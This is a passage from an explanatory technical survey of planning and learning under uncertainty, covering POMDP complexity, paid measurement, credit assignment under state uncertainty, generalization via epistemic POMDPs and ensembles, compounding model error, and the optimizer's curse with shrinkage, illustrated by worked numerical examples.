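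An exact planner has to consider plans that branch on every observation. Suppose it has n useful plans for the remaining steps. To add a step at the start, it pairs each first action with a choice of one of those plans for each observation, which gives |A| × n^|O| candidates, where |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations. The tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has three possible one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans, and more than 14 million four-step plans.

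The planner only needs to keep plans that are the best for at least one belief. Kaelbling and colleagues find that only five of the 27 two-step plans survive, and that the policy for the endlessly repeated problem is tiny. But checking which plans to discard also takes a lot of computation, and larger problems do not always shrink this well. There is no known bound on how large the optimal controller can be for a problem of a given size. Kaelbling and colleagues note that for some problems with only two states, the optimal policy requires the agent to count without limit, so no finite controller is enough.

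Spaan compares the computational complexity of the two kinds of problem. Solving an MDP is P-complete, which means an algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems. The largest problem that Cassandra and colleagues attempted in the mid-1990s had 23 states, four actions and 11 observations. Their algorithm took just under half an hour to find a policy with only four nodes.

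For this reason, *Acting Uncertainty* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien, 1996) compares several shortcuts in simulation and on a real robot. Later researchers found ways to approximate the belief plan. Point-based methods, which Spaan reviews, compute the best plan only for a sample of beliefs and reuse those plans for other beliefs. They rely on the agent meeting only a small part of the space of possible beliefs. If the designers choose the sample by simulating an agent that follows the MDP solution, it may contain none of the beliefs that a long investigation would produce, and the planner would then have a fault much like QMDP's.

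Other planners compute values on a grid of beliefs and interpolate between them, although regular grids become too large to handle as the number of states grows. Policy search adjusts a small controller directly, without computing belief values, but it can get stuck at a controller that no small change improves. An agent can also search a tree of actions and observations from its current belief. A cruder approach summarises the belief by its average and spread. This would not work for the robot that could be on either the fourth floor or the seventh, because the average puts it on a floor where it almost certainly isn't.

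### Measurement as a separate, paid action

In some problems the agent can learn its state exactly, but only through an expensive measurement, such as a sewer inspection or an invasive medical test. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020) models such cases by having the agent choose both an action and whether to measure the resulting state. Measuring reduces the agent's reward by c. If it does not measure, it has to estimate the state.

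Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, use QMDP for the first choice and add a value-of-information calculation for the second. The agent picks its action a by averaging Q_MDP over its belief. It then computes the measuring value,

MV(b, a) = −c + γ Σ b′(s′) [ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, ã) ]

where b′ is the belief it predicts for the next step and ã is the action it would take then if it did not measure. The agent measures if the result is at least zero. In Krale and colleagues' illustration, the next state will be s₀ with probability 0.8 and s₁ with probability 0.2, and each state has one action that earns 1. Without measuring, the agent picks the action for s₀ and earns 0.8 on average. With a measurement it always earns 1, so measuring is worthwhile up to a price of 0.2.

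This partly repairs QMDP, because the agent now measures when measuring would change its next action. However, it still chooses actions as if learning its state never reduced its reward. It may take a route that is only very slightly better for an agent that always knows its state, and then lose reward by having to measure on every step. Krale and colleagues prove that the loss can't be worse than this. An agent that measured on every step would always act correctly and lose only the reward deducted for measuring. The act-then-measure agent does at least as well, so it falls short of the optimum by at most c/(1 − γ).

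In two tests, the method had to learn the transition probabilities itself. In the first, the agent's first move took it to a good state with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a bad one. It could then finish, earning 1 in the good state and nothing in the bad one, or return to the start. Measuring increases the expected net reward here only if each measurement subtracts less than 0.16, because an agent that finds itself in the bad state has to start again and measure again. The second test was a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, where each move covered one or two squares with equal probability and each measurement subtracted 0.05 from the reward. The table shows average rewards after training, net of the deductions for measuring. The top row is the optimum calculated from the problem's probabilities.

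| Method | First test, price 0.05 | First test, price 0.10 | First test, price 0.20 | Ice grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.80 | – |
| Most-likely-state learner | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Act-then-measure | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Act-then-measure with extra simulated training | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Approximate belief planner | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

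The most-likely-state learner never measured, even when the penalty for measuring was small. The belief planner matched the best result at a penalty of 0.05 but stopped measuring at 0.10, where measuring was still worthwhile. On the ice it did much worse than act-then-measure. This planner used a learned model and chose each step from 25,000 simulated futures. An exact belief planner with a correct model could not have done worse than a shortcut like act-then-measure, so the results reflect the limits of the planner's search and model as well as its method. The averages come from only five training runs, and some of the small differences are probably noise. When moves on the ice could also go sideways, every method scored between 0.02 and 0.04.

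Later work relaxes the assumptions behind this set-up. *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (2023) considers an agent that knows the transition probabilities only to within a range, and finds that some versions of act-then-measure then take measurements when they should not. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025), the agent cannot request a measurement and sees the state only when one of its actions triggers an observation, so its choice of action also determines how long it goes without seeing the state.

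A measurement may also do harm. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider a health app that prompts people to be more active. A survey reveals how committed a user is, but too many surveys make users less engaged. Sending a survey doesn't reduce the immediate reward, but it leads to a worse state later, and the planner has to weigh that harm against better-chosen prompts in the meantime. Gao and colleagues show that measuring can still raise the value of the best policy.

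Gao and colleagues also distinguish measuring a state from measuring a reward. An agent that is penalized for measuring its rewards can stop once it knows their averages. The state keeps changing at random, so the agent may need to keep measuring it even if its model is perfect. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies measuring rewards. Its method still learned better than an earlier one when measuring revealed the reward only 5% of the time.

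### Whether agents learn to look

Many reinforcement learners have no model or explicit belief and learn from reward alone. Some use a recurrent neural network that carries information from one step to the next, which could in principle learn to do what a belief does. Some memory is essential. Spaan describes a problem with two states that look the same, where one action switches from the first state to the second and the other switches back. The agent earns 1 for switching and loses 1 for staying. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always takes the same action gets −8 at best, and one that chooses at random averages 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and get at least 8.

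An agent with a memory will not necessarily gather information to put in it. In the tiger problem with an 85% accurate sensor, an agent that always listens gets an average reward of −1 per step. If it instead opens a door after a single report, its average falls to −3.75. The average becomes positive, at about 1.1, only if the agent waits until one side has two more reports than the other. A learner that improves by small changes could therefore settle on always listening, and would then never open a door and discover that the reports were useful.

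The way an agent learns can also keep it from ever measuring. Krale and colleagues explain that this happened to the most-likely-state learner in their tests because, after each step, it updates two values for the action it took, one with measuring and one without. It uses the same reward and next state for both but subtracts a penalty for measuring from the first, so measuring always ends up with the lower value, however much the information would have helped. The act-then-measure learner did learn useful measuring habits, but Krale and colleagues had built in the rule for valuing a measurement and made the agent measure the first 20 times it tried each action in a known state.

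Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on the question only indirectly. Recurrent networks did worse in Parac and colleagues' tests, but those tests measured success at the tasks and do not show whether a network would have led an agent to go back for a second look. Gao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect difficulty. Learning to act well in a general POMDP may require experience that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They prove that a polynomial amount is enough if the agent can give up some reward to see its true state and the numbers of states and actions are finite. Their health-app agent maintains an explicit belief about the user and uses it as the input to its learned action values, so it does not have to discover what to remember.

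## Why learned predictions are unreliable

Most of the planning methods described so far assume that the agent knows the correct value of each action in each state. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate those values, and its estimates can be wrong even if it updates its belief about its state perfectly. It may have credited past rewards to the wrong state, or seen too little to know what its actions do. Even if its model predicts the next step with only a small error, the model's predictions a hundred steps ahead can be badly wrong.

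### Credit for the wrong state

Suppose an agent uses a machine that is equally likely to be in either of two states. The machine pays 1 with probability 0.8 in state 1 and with probability 0.2 in state 2. The agent recognises the state correctly 75% of the time, and afterwards it sees only whether the machine paid. If it credits each result to the state it recognised, its estimate for state 1 settles at

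0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

and its estimate for state 2 settles at 0.35. More experience brings the estimates closer to these figures, not to 0.8 and 0.2.

As forecasts of what follows each sensor signal, 0.65 and 0.35 are correct. An agent that looks up the signal and reads off the number will be right on average. The trouble starts when it treats the numbers as values of the states and averages them over its belief, as QMDP does. After a signal for state 1 it then computes

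0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.575

which allows for the sensor's errors twice. If a safe alternative always paid 0.6, the agent would take it and give up an action worth 0.65. The numbers also go out of date when the sensor changes. With a new sensor that is right 95% of the time, a signal for state 1 means an average payment of 0.77, but the stored estimate is still 0.65.

Larsen, Leslie and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Weighted Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, call this way of learning "winner takes all". They compare it with a rule that updates the estimate for every state in proportion to the agent's belief in that state. The second rule gives worse estimates, which settle at 0.575 and 0.425, because each result also moves the estimate for the state that the agent thinks less likely. This adds to the errors that the sensor already causes.

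Both rules ignore a piece of evidence. The reward itself indicates which state the agent was in, since a payment is more likely in state 1. Larsen and colleagues therefore have the agent update its belief once more, after it sees the reward r, and use the result to share out the credit:

P(s | r) = b(s) f(r | Q(s)) / Σ b(s′) f(r | Q(s′))

Q(s) ← Q(s) + α P(s | r) [r − Q(s)]

Here b(s) is the belief before the reward arrives, Q(s) is the current estimate for state s, and α is a small learning rate. The term f(r | Q(s)) is the probability of reward r if Q(s) were the true average for that state.

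Suppose the estimates are already correct and the sensor indicates state 1. A payment raises the agent's belief in state 1 from 0.75 to 0.923, and no payment lowers it to 0.429. A payment comes 65% of the time and raises the estimate for state 1 by α × 0.923 × 0.2. No payment comes 35% of the time and lowers the estimate by α × 0.429 × 0.8. Weighted by their probabilities, both changes equal 0.12α, so they cancel and the estimate stays at 0.8 on average.

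| Rule for sharing out credit | Estimate for state 1 (true value 0.8) | Estimate for state 2 (true value 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| All to the recognised state | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| In proportion to belief before the reward | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| In proportion to belief after the reward | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Larsen and colleagues also simulated rewards that varied around an average of 6 in one state and 2 in the other. Over 2,000 trials, the posterior-weighted rule found the right averages at most levels of recognition. When recognition was little better than chance, it sometimes learned them the wrong way round. A few early mistakes gave the agent the wrong idea of each state, which it then used to interpret everything that followed.

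The same weakness appears when the rewards change. In another simulation, the two states' average rewards swapped after 500 trials. Suppose the agent has learned that state 1 gives a reward of about 2 and state 2 about 6. After the swap, it is 90% sure it is in state 1 and receives 6. By its old estimates, a reward of 6 is so unlikely in state 1 that its belief in state 1 drops to 0.3%. It concludes that it misread the state and credits the reward to state 2, so its estimates never change. The cruder rules did adapt to the swap, though to the wrong values. The posterior-weighted rule also adapted when each trial gave either a fixed reward or nothing, because a single reward is then much weaker evidence about the state. It also helped to have the agent estimate how much the rewards vary, but not when recognition was poor.

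A result may surprise an agent because the payoffs have changed or because the agent is unsure of its state. If it suspects that the payoffs have changed, it should give new results more weight. But if it is unsure which state produced a result, it should give that result less weight in each state's estimate. Larsen and colleagues point out this conflict and leave a rule that handles both cases to later work.

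### How people share out credit

*Reinforcement Learning Under Uncertainty* (Ez-zizi, Farrell and colleagues, 2023) tested which kind of learner people resemble. In the larger of its two experiments, 61 people saw a light or dark patch on each trial and clicked on one of two shapes. One shape was correct for light patches and the other for dark ones, and participants had to learn which from small payments.

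For 31 of them, the patch was a mixture of black and white dots. The experimenters adjusted the mixture until each person could tell light from dark about 70% of the time, and a correct click always paid. The other 30 saw plain white or black patches, but a correct click paid only 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%. In either group, someone who knew the rule should have earned a payment on about 70% of trials. Halfway through the 200 trials, the experimenters swapped the two shapes without warning.

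People coped better with unclear patches than with unreliable payments. In the last 20 trials before the swap, 26 of the 31 people with unclear patches earned payments more than half the time, compared with 22 of the 30 with unreliable payments. After the swap, 20 of the 31 people with unclear patches improved and finished above chance, and another three didn't count as improving only because they had scored well from the start. Only about half of the people with unreliable payments improved and finished above chance. A smaller experiment, in which 24 people could read the patches 65% of the time, gave similar results for state uncertainty. Eight of the 12 people who faced a swap in that experiment finished above chance.

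The two groups were less evenly matched than intended. Ez-zizi and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices and estimated recognition at 85% to 89%, well above the planned 70%. People had apparently become better at reading the patches, although the experimenters had given them practice beforehand to prevent this. Practice could not make the payments in the other group more reliable. That group also chose more randomly, perhaps because some people kept testing whether the rule had changed.

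Among those with unclear patches, the winner-takes-all rule best fitted 14 people and the posterior-weighted rule best fitted seven. For the remaining ten, no model fitted clearly better than the others. A third model, in which people choose by recalling a few recent results, was not the best fit for anyone in this group. The people best fitted by the posterior-weighted rule mostly adapted slowly to the swap or not at all, as Larsen and colleagues' simulations would predict. In the smaller experiment, the comparison of models was inconclusive.

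The task gave participants little reason to use evidence better, so this result does not show that people are poor at using it. A winner-takes-all learner that recognized the state correctly 70% of the time would value the correct shape at 0.7 of a payment and the wrong one at 0.3. Both values are wrong for the states, but they rank the shapes correctly, which was all a participant needed. A third option with a guaranteed intermediate payment would have been a harder test. Naming each patch as light or dark in the practice stage may also have encouraged participants to commit to one answer. Ez-zizi and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Bruckner and others in which a mixture of committing to a state and keeping a belief over states best described the participants.

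### An unknown model as part of the state

Better sharing of credit does not help an agent that has too little experience to share out. Such an agent may see its state perfectly and still not know what its actions will do. The Bayesian solution is to treat the correct model as one more hidden fact. The state becomes a pair (M, s), where M is the true model and s is the ordinary state. The agent sees s but not M, and M stays the same throughout. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the agent updates its belief about M by

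b′(M) ∝ b(M) T_M(s, a, s′)

where T_M gives the transition probabilities under model M and "∝" means that the agent rescales the results to sum to 1. Learning is now a kind of belief update, and the agent's problem is a POMDP. Badings and colleagues describe this conversion for a finite list of possible models, where the hidden part of the state is simply the model's place in the list.

Planning in this larger problem is known as Bayes-adaptive planning. It takes into account that the agent will know more later, and this can change what it should do now. Take the two actions from the first section, where A pays 10 or loses 100 and B always pays 2. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of a model in which A always works, and otherwise A always fails. For a single choice, A is worth

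0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

and the agent should take B. With two choices, it should try A first. If A works it can use A again for a total of 20, and if A fails it can switch to B for a total of −98. That averages 8.2, compared with 4 for taking B twice. With ten choices the comparison is 81.8 to 20.

Suppose instead that A fails by chance one time in ten and the agent knows this. Choosing A once is still worth −1, but the agent learns nothing from it, so B is better however many choices remain. The probability of success on the first try is 0.9 in both cases, so an agent that stores only that number cannot tell them apart.

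Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is rarely possible because the agent would need to plan over beliefs about every unknown probability in its model, and a realistic model has thousands or millions of them. Most practical methods instead plan with a small sample of plausible models.

### Perfect in training

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) applies this idea to agents that finish learning before deployment. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are.

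In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map without error. Ordinary reinforcement learning will therefore teach it to use the map, because it finds the otters 100% of the time with the map and 95% of the time with the windows. But if the map reader gets only 80% of new maps right, the robot will find the otters 15 percentage points less often than it would have with the windows. Training rewards cannot be used to detect this problem, because a robot that has memorised the training maps scores the same as one that has learned to read maps. By the usual definition the robot sees its state, since the map contains everything it needs, but it doesn't know how to read new maps.

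Ghosh and colleagues formalise such cases as an epistemic POMDP. Each episode starts with a random draw of one model from those that fit the training data, weighted by the agent's belief in each. The agent then acts in that model until the episode ends, without being told which one it is. If the agent's initial beliefs about possible worlds are right, a policy's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in new situations, so the policy that is best in the epistemic POMDP is also the best one to deploy.

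The policy with the best average result across models may not be the best in any one of them. Suppose two models are equally likely and the agent has three actions, staying and two switches. Staying gives a reward of 0 in both models. One switch gives 1 in the first model and −2 in the second, and the other gives −2 in the first and 1 in the second. Staying is never the best action in either model, but each switch averages −0.5, so an agent without memory should stay. An agent with memory can do better by trying a switch once to learn which model is true, then always choosing the switch that gives 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its expected return is −0.5 + 9 = 8.5.

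A policy that is best in nearly all plausible models can still do badly on average. If an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the models and −200 per step in the rest, always taking it gives an average reward of about −1 per step. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar example to prove that such a policy can do worse than acting completely at random.

### Guessing again

Another test of the idea used a task close to ordinary image recognition. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to choose the correct label from ten. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. The agent was trained on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard method that learns action values with a neural network.

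Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to name pictures, and it learned to name each training picture correctly on the first guess. On a new picture, it sometimes guessed wrong and then kept repeating that guess, because its policy depended only on the picture, which had not changed. They compared it with two variants. After a mistake, one guessed at random and the other tried the remaining labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but both variants did better than the original agent on new pictures.

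Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and, when it is wrong, the other nine labels are equally likely.

| What the agent does after a wrong first guess | Average number of wrong guesses per picture |
|---|---|
| Repeats the guess | 4.0 |
| Guesses at random from all ten labels | 1.8 |
| Eliminates labels it has tried | 1.0 |

The agent can eliminate wrong guesses only if it remembers them. If it cannot, it should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs. With only two labels left, believed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it should pick the first 75% of the time. It then makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 if it picked each label with probability equal to its belief in that label.

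Randomness is useful only where the agent is unsure. Suppose an agent without memory faces ten left-or-right choices in a row, with a reward at either the far left or the far right. It should toss a coin at the first choice and then keep going the same way, which succeeds on half its attempts. If it chose at random every time, it would succeed on one attempt in 1,024. Many training methods encourage some randomness everywhere, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can do almost as badly as choosing completely at random.

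### An ensemble of policies

Ghosh and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEEP to approximate the epistemic POMDP. It draws several overlapping samples from the training levels and trains a separate policy on each, forming an ensemble. Differences between the samples represent the agent's uncertainty about the world. During training, LEEP also penalizes each policy for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescales the results to sum to 1. If every member gives "left" a probability of 0.9, the combined policy does the same. If one prefers left and another prefers right just as strongly, it chooses between them with equal probability.

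LEEP was tested with an ensemble of four policies on Procgen, a benchmark of games with randomly generated levels. After training on 200 levels of each game, agents using LEEP scored higher on new levels than agents with standard training in three games, and about the same in a fourth. When agents had only 50 levels of the Maze game to learn from, standard training made them worse on new mazes than an untrained random policy, while LEEP avoided this. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty did better than a single policy but worse than LEEP, so the gain did not come only from having several policies.

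LEEP acts more or less at random when the members of its ensemble disagree, which makes it slow to get out of a maze. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie et al., 2023) replaces the randomness with deliberate exploration. Its method, ExpGen, trains an ensemble to earn rewards and a separate policy to visit as many different states as possible. When the ensemble agrees on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent explores until it reaches a state where the ensemble agrees again.

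This works because exploring carries over to new levels much better than reward-seeking does. The next table shows how much performance drops from the 200 training levels to new ones.

| Game | Policy trained to explore | Policy trained to earn rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent can memorise the route to a reward more easily than a way of visiting everything. Their method, ExpGen, solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method, apparently LEEP. It also solved 74% of new levels of Heist, a game of keys and locks.

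These results from 2021 and 2023 are better evidence of why agents fail than of how well current agents play. In Grabowsky and colleagues' 2025 driving tests, the agent trained only on correct images also failed once errors appeared. That test deliberately changed the conditions, whereas the Procgen agents failed at the same game, on new levels from the generator that made their training levels.

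Exploring is a good response to uncertainty only when mistakes do little harm. In a maze, a wrong turn wastes a few steps. But if a wrong action could lose 100, as A can, an agent whose ensemble gives conflicting predictions might do better to take B.

### Errors over many steps

An agent that plans ahead feeds its model's forecasts back into the model. If the model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 100 steps in a row right with probability

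0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Accuracy per step is not enough to judge a long forecast, because the chance that the whole forecast is right also depends on whether the errors are independent. A model that is right on 99% of steps could predict 99 out of 100 routes perfectly, if all its errors fell on the remaining route. If it instead made exactly one error in every 100 steps, no forecast of 100 steps or more would be right throughout.

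Whether an early mistake matters later depends on the system. Suppose a robot's model adds 1 cm of error to the robot's predicted position at each step, always in the same direction, and each step also multiplies the existing error by a fixed factor.

| Factor per step | Example | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The robot follows a groove that pulls it back | 10 cm |
| 1 | The robot rolls across a flat floor | 50 cm |
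| 1.1 | The robot balances on a ridge | 11.6 m |

When a learned model makes a wrong forecast, it may describe a state unlike any in the training data, or one that could never occur. The model then predicts the next step from that state, where it is less reliable than its average accuracy suggests.

A standard result, often called the simulation lemma, limits the damage to the agent's value estimates. Let ε be the largest amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and action. Let δ be the largest error in its expected rewards. For any policy, the value V̂ computed with the model and the true value V satisfy

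|V̂ − V| ≤ δ/(1 − γ) + γε(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)²

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. An error in the rewards affects each step once, so its effect adds up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. An error in the transitions does more harm because it can put the agent in the wrong state for all the steps that follow. Each such error can change the value by up to (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), and the agent can make one at every step, which gives the square.

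The table assumes that rewards are between 0 and 1 and known exactly, and that the model assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong outcomes. The last column gives the error when the model predicts that a machine earning 1 per step will run forever, but the machine actually has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step.

| γ | Highest possible value | Bound on the error | Error for the machine |
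|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

With γ = 0.9 the bound is useful, and the machine's prediction error is close to it. With γ = 0.99 the bound rules out almost nothing, and the machine's true value is only about half the predicted value. An agent that chooses the policy that looks best in its model can lose up to twice the bound compared with the best policy, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee for LEEP contains the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)², so it also weakens as the agent plans further ahead.

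An agent that sees its state after every action can limit the build-up of errors by replanning from its actual state. The robot on the flat floor would then start each new plan with no error in its position. But replanning does not correct the model. An agent that used the model to choose an action for the machine would still expect the machine never to break down, however often the agent checked that it was running.

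### Disagreement as a warning

An agent can look for such errors by training several models on the same task and comparing their forecasts. The models start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the data. Their forecasts should be similar where data are plentiful, but they diverge where data are scarce because each model extrapolates differently. The usual measure of disagreement is the variance or standard deviation of the forecasts.

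Suppose five models predict the probability that action A will work. In one situation, all five predict 0.93. In another, four predict 0.99 and the fifth predicts 0.69. The average is 0.93 in both situations, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 0.12 in the second. The total variance of the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, is 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651 in both. In the second situation, 0.0144 of this is the variance between the models' predictions, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. The other 0.0507 is the average of p(1 − p) over the five predictions p, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

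If the agent chooses only once and trusts the average, the disagreement makes no difference, because A is worth 2.3 in both situations, slightly more than B. Disagreement matters if the agent can learn from a first attempt, as in the Bayes-adaptive example, or if it doubts that five models cover every possibility. Some methods send the agent to collect data where its models disagree. Others, which a later section covers, lower the value of an action by an amount that grows with the disagreement.

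### When all the models are wrong together

Models that agree can all be wrong, because they usually share a design and most of their data. If each policy in LEEP is trained on 200 levels drawn at random, with repeats, from the 200 available, it trains on about 127 different levels, and any two policies have about 80 in common. Resampling also can't add a kind of level that is missing from the original 200. If every map in the zookeeper's training zoos had north at the top, all the map readers trained on them might choose the same wrong enclosure in a zoo whose map had south at the top.

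Agreement between models is much weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be wrong less than once in 50,000 cases. Now suppose that in 5% of cases a shared fault makes all five wrong together, and their other errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but a unanimous answer is now wrong 6.5% of the time. An agent that assumed all errors were independent and relied on unanimous forecasts to choose A would expect nearly 10 from it but get 2.9 on average.

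A small ensemble can also miss a hazard that the data allow for. If one in ten plausible models contains a hazard, a random sample of four models will leave it out about 66% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues used only four policies because larger ensembles needed too much computer memory, and they describe their approximation as crude. Adding members would reduce this risk, but it would not help with a hazard that none of the plausible models contains. The agent has to compare its forecasts with what happens to find that kind of error.

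## Why the action with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

An agent can expect too much from the action it chooses even if its estimates are right on average. Every estimate contains some error, and the action with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overestimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it can be large.

### How choosing creates a bias

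Let μᵢ be the true value of action i, meaning the expected utility the agent would calculate with unlimited time and data, and let Vᵢ be its estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so if the agent estimated the same action many times over, the average would equal μᵢ. Let k be the action with the highest estimate and m the action that is really best. Then

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_m

The left-hand inequality holds because k has the highest estimate, and the right-hand one because m has the highest true value. V_m is unbiased, so the last term averages zero. The agent's disappointment, V_k − μ_k, is therefore zero or more on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average is above zero if errors sometimes lead the agent to a worse action.

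In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an agent that picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

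The effect is weaker when the options differ in value, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in their simulation made the disappointments they first published too small. The table gives the corrected figures from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

| Separation Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
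|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The effect is also weaker when the estimates share errors. Suppose two actions have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent overrates its choice by 0.5 on average. If the errors always match, the average overestimate is zero. Shared errors made agreement between models misleading in the previous section, but they do less harm here because an error common to every action does not change which action has the highest estimate.

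An action can be overrated and still be the right choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a 2026 post, also called *The optimizer's curse*. An agent with three equally reliable estimates and no other information should still take the action with the highest one. The overestimate matters when the agent compares that action with an alternative whose value it knows more accurately. Suppose three risky actions are each worth 1.5, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and a safe action always yields 2. At least one of the three estimates will be above 2 about 67% of the time, and the agent will then give up the safe action for a worse one. With only one risky action, this would happen 31% of the time.

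### When some estimates are noisier than others

The problem is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0. If every error has a standard deviation of 1, each action has a 10% chance of getting the highest estimate. If one action's error has a standard deviation of 5 instead, that action gets the highest estimate about 38% of the time, and its estimate in those cases averages about 4.9. It gets the lowest estimate just as often, but the agent never chooses it in those cases.

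A reader of Muehlhauser's article made up a game with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but the reader labeled each one by starting at 45, adding one random number up to 20 and subtracting another. The nine labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of the worse boxes look better than the best one, and a player who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins.

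### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is the agent's probability distribution for the true value before it sees the estimate. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation s, the corrected value is

μ̂ = wV + (1 − w)m, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

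Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves.

For a new example, let the prior mean be 0 and the prior standard deviation 3. Action A has an estimate of 10 with an error of 5, and action B has an estimate of 6 with an error of 1. The corrected values are

A: 10 × 9 / (9 + 25) ≈ 2.6

B: 6 × 9 / (9 + 1) = 5.4

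so the agent should choose B, although A's estimate is 4 higher. There is still a chance of about 16% that A is really the better action.

The agent avoids this curse by choosing the action with the highest corrected value, provided the prior and the error sizes are correct. A corrected value, or posterior mean, is right on average given the estimates the agent has seen, whereas an unbiased estimate is right on average given the true value, which the agent does not know. Over all the occasions when the agent sees estimates of 10 and 6 like these, B's true value will average 5.4. Choosing B because 5.4 is the larger number does not change that average, so the expected disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that choosing by posterior means yields at least as much value on average as choosing by the raw estimates.

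This makes the corrected values too low for actions that really are exceptional. An action truly worth 10, with an estimation error of 5, would get a corrected value of 2.6 on average. But such actions are so rare under this prior that most estimates of 10 with that much error belong to worse actions.

The correction depends on the prior, as the next table shows for the same two estimates.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Corrected A | Corrected B | Better action |
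|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.0 | B |
| 0 | 3 | 2.6 | 5.4 | B |
| 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 5.9 | A |
| 5 | 3 | 6.3 | 5.9 | A |

With a prior mean of 0, A is the better choice when the prior standard deviation is above about 5.9. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that an agent's prior will usually be too wide, because it reflects the agent's ignorance as well as the real variation between actions. Suppose the true values of three actions have a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors in the agent's estimates, but the agent assumes a prior standard deviation of 3. It will shrink its estimates by 10% when it should shrink them by half, and the correction will remove only a fifth of the disappointment.

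An agent that has estimated many comparable actions can work out the prior from those estimates. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. For example, if the estimates have a variance of 34 and the errors have a variance of 25, the true values have a variance of 9, which gives the prior standard deviation of 3 used above. This calculation requires a good estimate of the error variance. Gelman favours a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior and the individual values together.

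### Separate evidence for choosing and valuing

An agent without a prior can still estimate the value of its choice without bias if it has two independent estimates of each action. It picks the action with the highest estimate in one set, then takes that action's value from the other set. The errors in the second set had no influence on the choice, so they average zero.

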